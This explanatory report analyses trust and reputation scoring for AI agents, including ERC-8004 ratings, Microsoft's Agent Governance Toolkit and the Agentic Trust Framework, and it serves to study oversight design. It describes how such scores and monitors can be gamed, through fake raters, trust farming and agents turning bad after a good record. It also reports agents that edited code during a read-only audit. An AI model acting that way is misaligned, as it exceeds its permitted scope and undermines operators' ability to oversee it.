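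The standard leaves open who counts as a client. In one version of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a client gives a score from 0 to 100 but needs an authorisation signed by the agent's owner or operator, who could presumably withhold it from a dissatisfied customer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the deployed registries enforce only one rule, which is that owners may not rate their own agents. An owner can evade it by opening a new wallet. The standard leaves further protection to whoever reads the scores. According to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a library for using the registry, callers should name the raters they want to include.

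Few of the ratings have any visible link to real work. More than 98% of the records on three blockchains contain neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task, according to figures cited in *AgentValve*. The registry summarizes ratings with a plain mean, so an old rating counts as much as a new one, and a single top rating lifts the typical rated agent past a threshold of 90. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* puts the cost of faking a reputation at $0.0027 on the cheapest of the three chains. One reviewer submitted 1,181 records about the same agent.

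A better formula would barely help. At $0.0027 per rating, a new agent can reach a score of 0.90 for about 2 cents under the Beta model, which requires eight perfect ratings, and about 6 cents under Cairn's composite, which requires 22. Such a ledger is informative only if each record refers to a result that someone other than the rater can check.

### Building trust cheaply and starting again

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings beforehand by rating each other and making honest sales. An agent can also build up a good record before it is given harder work, without anyone intending to deceive, because a cautious operator assigns the easy tasks first.

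An agent that succeeds at 95 easy tasks and fails at 5 hard ones has a Beta score of 0.94. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. If each hard task counts ten times as much as an easy one, the score falls to 0.65. That is still far above the 0.14 (1/7) the agent would get if hard tasks were scored separately.

Forgetting also affects how much a single failure lowers an agent's score. After 100 successes, one failure barely lowers the score in a ledger without forgetting, from 0.990 to 0.981. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score drops from 0.917 to 0.833, but seven more successes undo half of the drop. An agent could therefore alternate between good and bad behaviour and keep a respectable score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) surveys earlier reputation systems and lists this oscillation among the problems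 that one of them, TrustGuard, addresses. MiniRep borrows its quick reaction to bad results from TrustGuard. Lowering the score quickly and raising it slowly removes much of the gain from alternating, but an honest agent's score also takes longer to recover from bad luck.

An agent with a bad record can also come back under a new name. In the Beta model, an agent with a score of 0.11 would return at 0.5, and Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity. Sporas, another early reputation system, starts every newcomer at the minimum score so that a new name gains nothing, but honest newcomers then have to build up their scores from that minimum. Johnson's protocol similarly gives new agents minimal voting weight and closer scrutiny. Resets deal with the opposite case, in which the model changes but the name stays the same.

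An attacker can also use new names to create fake raters. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes an addition to the Beta system that removes raters who disagree with the majority. Once the fake raters outnumber the honest ones, this filter removes the honest ones. Since a wallet costs almost nothing, an attacker can afford enough fake raters to form a majority. An operator can avoid fake raters by keeping a private ledger of outcomes it has checked itself, but it will have far fewer outcomes to count.

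### Confident and hedged failures

Even a ledger with honest raters and a well-chosen half-life does not record how sure the agent sounded. Agents A and B from the first section each succeeded on 80 of 100 tasks, so the Beta model gives both a score of 81/102, or 0.794. Agent B flagged 17 of its 20 failures as doubtful and Agent A flagged none, but each failure adds 1 to $s$ whether or not the agent flagged it.

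The newer systems share this omission. Cairn's raters can grade accuracy, latency, cost, reliability, safety and two kinds of efficiency, but they can't separately grade whether the agent's confidence was justified. Johnson acknowledges that agents can confidently state falsehoods without ill intent, and that a protocol that judges conduct can't detect this because the agent has followed every rule. ERC-8004 lets clients add their own tags to a score, so they could record overconfidence, but they don't have to.

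Since both Cairn and the original Beta system accept partial successes, an operator could try to include confidence in the same ledger. Each task would count as 1 minus its Brier penalty instead of 1 or 0. A failure at 57.5% confidence would count as 0.67, and one at 95% as only 0.10. Agent A would score 0.81 and Agent B 0.87.

This separates the two agents, but the result is no longer a success rate. An agent that always states 50% confidence would earn 0.75 per task whether it is right half the time or every time, although it would need constant checking in the first case and none in the second. The operator therefore has to keep the confidence record alongside the success record, with the same tasks and dates in both.

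## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and its hourly trust decay

The ledgers described so far let old evidence lose weight. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses a blunter method, taking points off an agent's score for every hour that passes without a good result. Microsoft released the toolkit in early April 2026 as open-source software that a company installs around its own agents. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, one part checks every action against the company's rules before the agent can carry it out. Another part, AgentMesh, gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000.

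Microsoft's documents contradict one another on several details of the score. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from the current specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft dated 17 May. The documentation page *AgentMesh Rust crate* still labels the software a public preview, so some of these details may change.

### How results move the score

The score has five dimensions. This table lists the sources of their signals, as given in the main tutorial, Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*.

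| Dimension | Weight | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | checks by the policy engine |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | keeping to budgets for tokens and computing |
| Output quality | 0.20 | acceptance of the work by downstream users |
| Security posture | 0.25 | staying within permitted boundaries |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | successful identity checks with other agents |

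Every signal has a value $v$ between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and moves the score $q$ of its dimension a tenth of the way towards that value:

$$q_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,q_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,v.$$

The total trust score is 1,000 times the weighted sum of the five dimensions. The moving average discounts older observations at the same rate as a Beta ledger with a factor of 0.9.

If an agent has a perfect score of 1,000, one rejected piece of work lowers its output quality from 1 to 0.9. Output quality has a weight of 0.20, so the score falls by 20 points. Each accepted piece then restores a tenth of the remaining loss. Seven accepted pieces restore just over half of the 20 points, and it takes 29 to get within a point of 1,000.

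Repeated failures can't lower the score much either. If users reject everything the agent produces, output quality falls towards 0 and the total towards 800, because the other four dimensions don't change. An agent at 800 is still in the "trusted" tier, which Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* associates with write access and sensitive data. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of 100 tasks in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. Even if the operator logged every outcome correctly, the model would average about 870 with an otherwise clean record.

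Successes also count for more than failures. In Microsoft's tutorial, a successful task sends a 1 to both output quality and policy compliance, while a failed task only sends a 0 to output quality. Microsoft's reason is that an agent can fail without breaking any rules, but an agent can also succeed while breaking them. The difference matters most for a new agent, which starts at 500. If each dimension starts at its midpoint, the first success adds 22.5 points and the first failure subtracts 10. Twenty-one successes in a row take the agent past 700 and into the trusted tier, without any evidence about its security or efficiency.

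### Tiers and revocation

The specification has five tiers: verified partner from 900, trusted from 700, standard from 500, probationary from 300, and untrusted below that. By default the software revokes an agent's credentials when its score falls below 300. A companion specification, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), uses the same limits.

The toolkit's documents give inconsistent score limits. In the main tutorial, the standard tier starts at 400 and the probationary tier at 200, so an agent at 250 is both on probation and already revoked. The architecture post by mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, sorts agents into "rings" of permission and gives those above 400 standard access to tools, whereas Microsoft's *Trust and Identity* sets that limit at 500. An agent at 450 can therefore use its tools under the first document but needs approval under the second.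 Even the May specification uses 400 in one place, when two agents verify each other. Microsoft says this is intentional because the other agent has already passed a cryptographic check, but that check establishes the agent's identity, which has no bearing on how well it works. Operators should set the limits explicitly and ignore the tier names.

Bad work alone can't get an agent revoked. Under the same midpoint assumption, a new agent's score falls towards 400 and stays there if every output is rejected. A separate monitor quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after 20 failed tool calls in a row, but a wrong answer usually involves no failed calls.

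The operator can also choose the size of a penalty. In *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, a Japanese walkthrough of the .NET version, the application's code subtracts 150 points for a simulated anomaly. A check in the weather tool's code then blocks the agent's next request.

### Two points an hour

By default, an agent loses 2 points for every hour since its last positive signal, down to a floor of 100. An agent at 800 reaches 700 after 50 hours and then drops out of the trusted tier. A weekend without positive signals, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, is long enough for this and takes away 128 points. Each positive signal adds 5 points in the decay module, so the agent needs 26 of them to make up the loss.

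The clock measures time since the last positive signal, whether or not the agent has been idle. An agent that worked all weekend would lose the same 128 points if nobody graded its work until Monday.

Microsoft's calibration guide describes a much gentler rule, under which an agent loses 2 points a day after seven idle days. A trusted agent's score can't decay below 500, or a verified partner's below 700, so that scheduled downtime doesn't lock anyone out. The table compares the two rules for an agent that starts at 800.

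| Time without a positive signal or activity | Specification's default | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hours (a weekend) | 672 | 800 |
| 7 days | 464 | 800 |
| 14 days | 128 | 786 |
| 30 days | 100 | 754 |

The guide calls its formula a daily loss, but its stated maximum of 46 points by day 30 only makes sense as a running total. The agent leaves the trusted tier after 50 hours under one rule and 57 days under the other. The companion specification lets implementers choose the rate.

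Decay could get a good agent revoked, because the floor of 100 is below the revocation threshold of 300. An agent at 800 would cross the threshold after 250 hours, or about ten days, and a new agent waiting for its first job would cross it after just over four days. In Microsoft's tutorial, one component computes the score from results and revokes agents, while another keeps its own copy of the scores and applies the decay. Decay leads to revocation only if the operator's code passes the lowered score back to the first component. The tutorial's complete example omits the decay component, so an operator who copied it would get no decay.

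### The security case for decay

In a post, mosiddi calls decay a critical feature and argues that an agent has to keep demonstrating that it deserves trust. The launch announcement lists decay among the defences against rogue agents. Decay is sensible if the score is seen purely as a permission, because withdrawing unused rights does little harm. A forgotten agent with the right to deploy software is a risk however well it used to work, because anyone who takes it over inherits that right.

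But the score is also supposed to reflect how good the agent's work is. An unchanged agent doesn't get worse over an idle weekend, though the quality of its work becomes less certain. The score can't express that uncertainty because it doesn't measure how much evidence it is based on. An agent with ten results loses points as fast as one with ten thousand. After 400 hours, an agent that had 900 points and one that had 300 are both at 100, so the score no longer shows the difference between their records.

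Decay also does little against an attacker who takes over a busy agent and keeps its users happy, because the agent will continue to receive positive signals and its score won't decay. The toolkit already has better tools for stale access, since credentials expire after 15 minutes by default and keys are due for replacement after 24 hours. An operator worried about a long absence could leave the score alone and review the agent's first few tasks when it returns. That would limit the damage from a takeover and produce new evidence about the agent's work.

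### Penalties for neighbouring agents

The decay module also spreads penalties between agents that have worked together. A violation of severity $s$, from 0 to 1, costs the offender $100s$ points. An agent $d$ steps away loses

$$100\,s \times w \times 0.3 \times 0.5^{d},$$

where $w$ is the strength of the connection, which reaches its maximum after 100 interactions. The penalty travels two steps at most. In the tutorial's example, a violation of severity 0.5 costs the offender 50 points and its neighbour 7.5.

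This makes sense if the two agents share something that could have gone wrong in both, such as a poisoned document or a stolen key. It makes less sense for an agent that merely passes work to many others. A coordinator with 20 close neighbours would lose 150 points if each of them committed one such violation, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the coordinator. Good results don't spread this way, and under the companion specification, an agent that trusts another must not automatically trust the agents that the other one trusts. Spreading only the penalties is reasonable caution in a security system, but it means that part of an agent's score can reflect its neighbours' behaviour. That part has to be discounted when the score is used to estimate the agent's chance of success.

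### Detecting a change in behaviour

A third function looks for sudden changes in what an agent does. It compares the agent's mix of actions in the last hour with the mix over the last 30 days, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $r_i$ is the recent share of action $i$ and $b_i$ its usual share, the divergence is

$$\sum_i r_i \ln \frac{r_i}{b_i}.$$

It measures how surprising the recent actions would be to someone who knew only the old pattern. It is 0 when the two mixes of actions are identical, and the toolkit raises an alert when it exceeds 0.5.

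Suppose an agent normally splits its actions evenly between reading files and querying a database. An hour with 90% reads gives a divergence of 0.37 and no alert, while an hour of nothing but reads gives 0.69 and an alert. The measure is far more sensitive to actions the agent has never taken before, because their usual share is practically zero. Three new actions in 100 are enough to set it off. (The tutorial's demonstration records 100 ordinary actions and 20 new ones in quick succession. All of them fall within the last hour, so by the specification's own rules there is no older behaviour to compare them with and no alert.)

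This function fits the problem of outdated evidence better than the toolkit's others because it checks for a sign that the agent or its work has changed. But it will miss many changes. It produces no alert if a replacement model edits the same files as often as the old one but introduces more bugs, and it may well produce one for a harmless new assignment. The alert doesn't lower the score by itself. The operator has to write the code that responds to it, which could check the next 20 results instead of deducting points.

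### Acceptance as a proxy for quality

Output quality is the only dimension directly concerned with whether the work is right. Microsoft's companion specification defines it as quality and accuracy, but the tutorial bases it on whether the recipient accepts the work. Acceptance reflects accuracy only if the recipient checks the work, which an automated test suite that rejects faulty code does but a manager who skims a report before a meeting probably doesn't. The tutorial's complete example is even less strict. It logs a successful task whenever a tool call goes through, so writing the wrong figure into a spreadsheet would count as good output.

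Agents A and B from the first section are both right on 80 of 100 tasks. Agent A sounds certain every time, so its user accepts all 100 results, and its output quality approaches 1. Agent B expresses doubt about 40 results. Its user checks those and rejects 17 that are wrong, so Agent B's output quality settles around 0.83. With the other dimensions equal, Agent B scores 34 points less because it helped its user find its mistakes. If Agent A has 910 points, Agent B has 876, and only Agent A is a "verified partner".

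Agent A's missed errors may be discovered later, but someone would have to trace each one to the agent and log it as a failure. Until then, any wording that makes users more willing to accept work also raises the score, so selecting agents for high scores would partly select for persuasiveness.

### Adding a signal for confidence

None of the five dimensions compares what an agent claimed with what turned out to be true. According to the tutorial, operators can add their own dimensions through a function called record_signal, but this looks difficult. In the Rust source code, Microsoft's *reward_support.rs* defines the dimensions as a fixed list of five, and the signal in the tutorial's own example is recorded under one of these, security posture. An operator would have to change the code or record the confidence signal under an existing dimension, presumably output quality.

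A suitable value for this signal is 1 minus the Brier penalty, as in the Beta ledger. Agent A averages 0.82 and Agent B averages 0.87.

Adding these confidence signals one for one to the acceptance signals would still leave the wrong agent ahead, with output quality averaging 0.91 for Agent A and 0.85 for Agent B. To reverse the order, the confidence signal would have to count more than three times as much as acceptance. Since the confidence signal requires a checked outcome anyway, the operator might as well use that outcome for output quality and drop the acceptance signal for that task.

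A sixth dimension would keep confidence separate, but at a weight of 0.10 the difference between the two agents would amount to less than 6 points out of 1,000. Confidence may fit better in the trust ceiling, an upper limit that the software enforces at every update. Microsoft introduced ceilings so that an agent couldn't create helpers with higher scores than its own. An operator could also set a ceiling of 699 for any agent whose confidence gap exceeds, say, 10 points, which would keep it out of the trusted tier however much its users liked its work. The ceiling would apply to all of the agent's work, though, because the toolkit's score doesn't distinguish between domains. An agent that is good at bug fixes and bad at database migrations gets a single output quality score covering both.

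### Evidence that the score works

Apparently no one has published an independent test of whether agents with higher scores do better work. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests, but these can only show that the code does what its developers intended. The consultancy Rubinlake rates the toolkit "Assess" in its *Agent Governance Toolkit* entry, which includes no measurements of the score.

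In *Why Microsoft's Trust Score Validates the Gap It Can't Fill*, the most detailed outside commentary, Pico points out that every signal comes from the company running the toolkit, so an agent that has earned 900 points at one company starts at 500 at the next. Pico is building a service that would share trust between companies using data from the toolkit, so the criticism is partly a sales pitch. Starting again at 500 may also be right, because the new company's work and rules will differ.

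An operator could easily run the missing test by recording the score before each task, checking a random sample of results whether or not users accepted them, and comparing success rates between tiers. The operator could use the same records to determine whether the decay is warranted for its own agents. If agents returning from a week's break succeed as often as they did before it, the hourly deduction is making the score less accurate.

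## Promotion, demotion and reset in the Agentic Trust Framework

The Agentic Trust Framework (ATF) gives each agent one of four job titles instead of a running score, and the agent must earn each promotion. Josh Woodruff, the founder of MassiveScale.AI, created the open specification, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presented it in February 2026. Woodruff counts Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit among its first implementations in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (2026).

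Every agent starts as an Intern, which can read data and write reports but can't change anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) gives these requirements for promotion:

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | observe and report | none | none | none |
| Junior | recommend actions, each of which a person must approve | 2 weeks | no threshold | above 99% |
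| Senior | act, then notify people | 4 weeks | above 95% | above 99.5% |
| Principal | act alone within its domain and escalate edge cases | 8 weeks | above 99% | above 99.9% |

Performance is one of five gates for promotion. An agent must also pass a security review, show business value, have no critical incidents at its current level, and get approval from its technical and business owners. Promotion to Principal also requires adversarial testing and a risk committee's consent. The quickest route from Intern to Principal takes 14 weeks.

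A follow-up paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), keeps the same four levels. Nobody certifies agents against them yet. Carrington reports in *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework* that MassiveScale.AI's assessment and audit programmes are only at the waiting-list stage.

### Acceptance or accuracy

The Agentic Trust Framework gives two different thresholds for promotion from Junior to Senior. The performance gate requires accuracy above 95%, but the description of the Junior level requires a recommendation acceptance rate above 95%. These rates can differ widely. If an agent makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who misses 16 of the errors accepts 96% of the work, so the agent meets the acceptance threshold with an accuracy of only 80%. Measuring acceptance also favours agents that never express doubt, as it did in Microsoft's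 output quality score.

The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the risks at the Junior level. Yet its one case study, of a healthcare IT team, relies on approvals. More than 95% of the agent's recommendations were approved without changes by the end of the first month. The team also measured their quality, but the article gives no figure.

An operator can correct for inattentive reviewers by planting errors among the recommendations. Suppose a reviewer rejects 4% of the real recommendations and catches 40% of the planted errors. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, and the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation, the agent's true error rate is about 4%/40%, or 10%. The agent is therefore about 90% accurate, although the reviewer accepted 96% of its work.

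The gates set a minimum time but no minimum number of tasks. An agent that makes only 20 recommendations in four weeks must get all of them right to exceed 95%, and an agent with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of doing so. Ruling out a true rate of 95% or lower at the usual 5% significance level takes 59 correct results in a row, and ruling out 99% or lower takes 299. The 99% test comes at the Senior level, where people no longer approve each action and only hear about it afterwards. Unless the operator deliberately samples and checks the agent's work, fewer outcomes will be checked at this level, even though the test requires more.

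### Escalation without a test of calibration

None of the five gates tests calibration, and neither does any of the 25 requirements in Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), a self-assessment of the toolkit against version 0.9.0 of the framework. The closest requirement is explainability, which concerns retrieving the reasons for an agent's decisions. Microsoft considers it met because every policy decision comes with a reason. From that reason, an auditor can learn why the policy engine allowed an action, but not how sure the agent was that the action was right.

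The omission matters most at the top level, because a Principal is supposed to handle routine work alone and escalate edge cases, so it has to recognise which cases it might get wrong. Agent A, which is 95% confident about everything, would escalate nothing. An operator could test for this ability at the Junior level, where a person already judges every recommendation. If the agent stated its confidence each time and the operator checked the results independently, the operator would know after four weeks whether the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

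### Demotion and the price of a violation

According to RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), a critical incident sends an agent at any level back to Intern, three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level, and a change to the underlying model resets the evaluation entirely. RuleMesh sells compliance software and isn't connected with the Cloud Security Alliance, so its account of the framework is second-hand. The Alliance's own article states that a Principal is demoted automatically after "any significant incident", but it doesn't specify by how many levels or mention changes of model.

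Sending an agent back to Intern after a critical incident is easy to defend, since the operator loses some convenience but avoids a possible repeat. A clean record is much weaker evidence for promoting one. An agent that causes an average of one critical incident a quarter still has a 54% chance of going eight weeks without one. The rule on minor incidents counts them without adjusting for how much work the agent does. If one task in 1,000 leads to a minor incident, an agent that does 3,000 tasks in the period will average three incidents, while one that does 100 will almost never lose a level.

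Demotion also has to take effect in every system that grants permissions. Microsoft says its toolkit has no single controller to coordinate demotion across its permission rings, trust tiers and capabilities. An agent could therefore lose its tier but keep some of the permissions that came with it.

Other schemes build the same imbalance into a numerical score. In Nomotic's *Verifiable Trust*, an allowed action adds 0.01 to a score that starts at 0.5, while a violation (an action that the software refuses) takes away 0.05. If a fraction $p$ of an agent's actions are acceptable and a violation costs $k$ times what a success earns, the score rises on average only when

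$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With $k = 5$, the dividing line is a success rate of 83%. The score of an agent that succeeds 85% of the time drifts up towards the maximum, while the score of one that succeeds 80% of the time drifts down towards zero. In the long run, the score therefore shows which side of the line an agent is on, but little else about its success rate. Nomotic adds another 0.005 when an action completes successfully, which lowers the line to 77%. An operator who wants the line at 90%, the threshold for unchecked work in the running example, would set $k$ to 9, which is also the penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence target of 0.9.

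The imbalance probably doesn't prevent trust farming, in which an agent does many low-risk tasks to earn the right to one dangerous action, although Nomotic argues that it does. An agent doing easy work commits no violations, so the size of the penalty never affects it. Twenty harmless actions raise a new agent's trust score to 0.7, and above that level the software lets borderline actions through.

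Heavy penalties help against an agent that turns bad later. In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) simulated agents writing to a shared memory. Some behaved well for 100 operations and then began to insert contradictory content. Their trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks writing. With the same starting values, a Beta score that weighted good and bad operations equally would have fallen only to 0.50 after 100 of each.

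The update formula in the same paper would respond more slowly. It divides each change by $1 + 0.01n$, where $n$ is the number of signals so far, so that a long history stabilises the score. With the heaviest penalty of 0.03, an agent with a score of 1 and 100 good signals would fall below 0.3 after about 53 flagged writes. With 1,000 good signals, the same fall would take nearly 290 flagged writes, so the agent could do far more damage before the system blocked it.

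Promotion rules based on a few recent results can promote an agent by chance. The documentation page *Trust Model* describes a scheme that promotes an agent after 20 successful runs without a rollback (someone undoing its change) and demotes it after one rollback. The scheme keeps a separate record for each class of task, and people always have to approve irreversible actions. If every failure leads to a rollback, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will, on average, need about 72 attempts to get 20 clean runs in a row and then keep the promotion for about ten runs.

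Agent Control Plane's *Agent Graduation Ladder* is meant to prevent such flip-flopping. It sets an agent's level by its accuracy over the last 50 graded requests, and demotes the agent only if accuracy falls 2 points below the minimum for that level. But 2 points is just one request out of 50. At a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by 6 or 7 points, so the buffer would have to be several times larger to make much difference.

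### Why a new model voids old evidence

A success rate describes a particular combination of model, instructions and tools doing a particular kind of work. If the operator replaces the model, earlier results come from a system that no longer exists, but a half-life of three months would still give the previous day's results almost full weight. Month-old results from the current combination are better evidence than day-old results from the previous one, yet decay at any rate gives the newer results more weight. A reset when the combination changes avoids this problem.

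A RuleMesh test illustrates how a replacement agent can be as competent as the original but overstep its instructions. RuleMesh gave three coding agents, each with a different model, the same read-only job of checking a web application against 118 data-protection requirements. All three found the same critical gaps. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 edited no files, but those running on Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 changed source code they were only supposed to inspect. This was one vendor's test on one application, and the software around the models also differed.

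Carrington seems to go further, arguing that an agent's behaviour depends on everything in its current context, including the conversation so far and the results its tools have returned, so an agent can behave quite differently after three tool calls while holding the same credentials. A success rate is already an average over many contexts, so it remains useful as long as the new tasks bring a similar mix, even though Carrington's argument, taken literally, would make every past result irrelevant. The rate stops being useful if an attacker plants instructions in a document the agent reads, and resetting the score beforehand wouldn't help.

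RuleMesh's wording doesn't make clear whether a full reset sends the agent back to Intern or only restarts the clock at its current level. If the agent goes back to Intern, an operator who changes models every 13 weeks will never have a Principal, and has a reason to put off upgrades that might make the agent safer. If only the clock restarts, a Senior agent keeps the right to act while nobody knows how well its new model works. Restarting the clock could also erase two minor incidents just before the third.

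Testing the new version before it takes over avoids part of this problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a trust system with four autonomy tiers and a delivery gate that keeps degraded versions of an agent out of production. An operator could build such a gate by running the new version on stored tasks with known answers, which would also start its record before it does live work. The stored tasks have to be recent enough to resemble current ones.

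Resets also depend on someone noticing the change, so every logged outcome should include the versions of the model, instructions and tools. If a provider alters a hosted model without changing its name, the log will not show the change, and the operator has to rely on falling success rates or an alert for unusual behaviour.

### Keeping part of the record

Successive versions of an agent usually have something in common, so a full reset throws away some useful evidence. A partial reset keeps the earlier record as a prior, but gives it less weight. Suppose an agent has 90 successes and 10 failures when its model changes. The table shows its Beta score if the operator keeps all of this record, a tenth of it (9 successes and 1 failure) or none.

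| Results with the new model | Keep everything | Keep a tenth | Keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.892 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| 18 of 20 right | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 12 of 20 right | 0.844 | 0.688 | 0.591 |

If the new model is worse and fails 8 of 20 tasks, an operator who keeps the old model's entire record still has a score of 0.844. Keeping a tenth of the record gives a sensible starting estimate that 20 new results are enough to outweigh.

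The right fraction depends on how much success rates tend to change between versions. If they typically move by $\tau$, even an unlimited record of the old version leaves an uncertainty of about $\tau$ about the new one. An estimate from $n$ fresh results has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so the old record is worth at most

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

fresh results. With $p = 0.9$ and typical changes of 10 points, that is 9 results, or roughly a tenth of the agent's record. For a small edit to the instructions that typically moves the rate by 3 points, it is 100. An operator can estimate $\tau$ by comparing old and new versions on its own test tasks, though a reasonable estimate would take several changes.

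A partial reset has to specify both a starting score and how much evidence that score represents. The governance protocol ACGP lets an administrator reset an agent's score after an investigation, to 0.7 in the example in its *Trust System*. Three new failures would lower that score to 0.54 if it represents 7 successes and 3 failures, but only to 0.68 if it represents 70 successes and 30 failures. ACGP also requires a new risk assessment whenever an agent's capabilities change, and recommends one every quarter.

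After a change, an agent's record of stated confidence should probably count for less than its record of success, because overconfidence can turn into underconfidence in the next version, as it did between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### When an update restores trust

For the add-ons that agents use, an update can raise trust instead of voiding it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes a trust score for skills, which are third-party packages of code or instructions that give an agent a new ability. The score combines signals about a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history, and it decays exponentially while nobody maintains the skill. With an illustrative rate of 0.01 a day, trust after $t$ days is

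$$T(t) = T_0\,e^{-0.01t},$$

which halves in about 69 days. A skill that starts at 0.90 would be at 0.45 by then and at about 0.02 after a year.

Time without updates is a better sign of trouble for a skill than idle time is for an agent, because attackers find new weaknesses in old code and nobody fixes them in an abandoned skill. But some small tools are finished and need no updates, and a rule like this can't distinguish them from abandoned ones. A skill's low score also reduces the scores of skills that depend on it, because trust multiplies along chains of dependencies. A freshly updated skill at 0.90 that relies on another at 0.45 gets about 0.41.

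An update shows that someone still maintains the skill, but it also replaces the code that earlier users found reliable. If trust decayed only with time since the last update, the publisher of a malicious skill could keep its trust high with trivial edits. Koi Security, a security firm whose figures Bhardwaj cites, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. It would be safer to let an update improve the evidence of maintenance but void the evidence about behaviour until someone has inspected or tested the new version. For the agent that uses the skill, the update is a change of tools, which is a reason for at least a partial reset.

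### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also ties reassessment to change. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. This could apply to an operator that swaps the model inside a product it bought.

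Under the Act, replacing the model doesn't automatically count as a substantial modification. A provider that planned for the replacement and covered it in the original assessment may not need a new assessment. The ATF rule, as RuleMesh reports it, makes no such exception. The Act therefore gives providers a reason to test planned updates in advance. But its criterion concerns legal compliance, so a new model that makes somewhat more mistakes might not trigger a reassessment, even if it ought to lose some autonomy.

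Between assessments, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. A log of checked outcomes that records the agent's version for each one would serve this purpose and also support a trust score. Neither provision penalises a system for being idle.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the Act doesn't explicitly address agents, and offers its table matching ATF requirements to articles of the Act only as an illustration. The table matches incident response to Article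 62, the number in the 2021 draft, but the final Act puts the duty to report serious incidents in Article 73. Whether the high-risk rules cover an agent depends on its use, so they would usually cover one that ranks job applicants but not one that fixes bugs.

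## How people and AI agents grant and withdraw trust

When people and agents receive an agent's work, they decide whether to check it without following a formula. Their decisions often affect the agent's trust score, even though the operator can pick any formula for calculating it. Microsoft's toolkit counts accepted work, and registries such as ERC-8004 collect ratings. What these scores measure therefore depends on why people and agents trust an agent and why they stop.

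### Paying a coin to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by counting how often agents paid to check each other. Four agents played a series of escape-room games. Each solved its own arithmetic puzzle to get one part of a four-part password, and the team escaped if an agent volunteered the correct password. For the other three puzzles, an agent could see which teammates endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

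In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password frees everyone still alive. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score. An agent that trusts a teammate instead of paying to check the puzzle therefore saves a coin but may die as a result.

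Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it would be wrong. The others can only infer that D was wrong when another agent's answer conflicts with D's or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check a lot no matter what their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a copy that reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones. If the original checks less than the copy, it must be because of what it learned from past games.

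Chen looked at whether the agents skipped checks instead of asking them to rate D out of 100. An agent risks nothing by giving a rating, and nobody can tell from an answer of "80" what it would do next. When it skips a check, it risks missing its teammate's error. If it makes the trade-off described in the first section, it skips the check only when it thinks the probability of an error is below $c/L$, so skipping puts an upper limit on the error rate it expects. Ratings and behaviour can also differ, as in the research on people that Everett and colleagues review. However, a count of skipped checks only measures how much an agent trusts its teammate, and that trust may be undeserved.

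### How agents' trust forms and breaks

Chen tested six models. The table gives the number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
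| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

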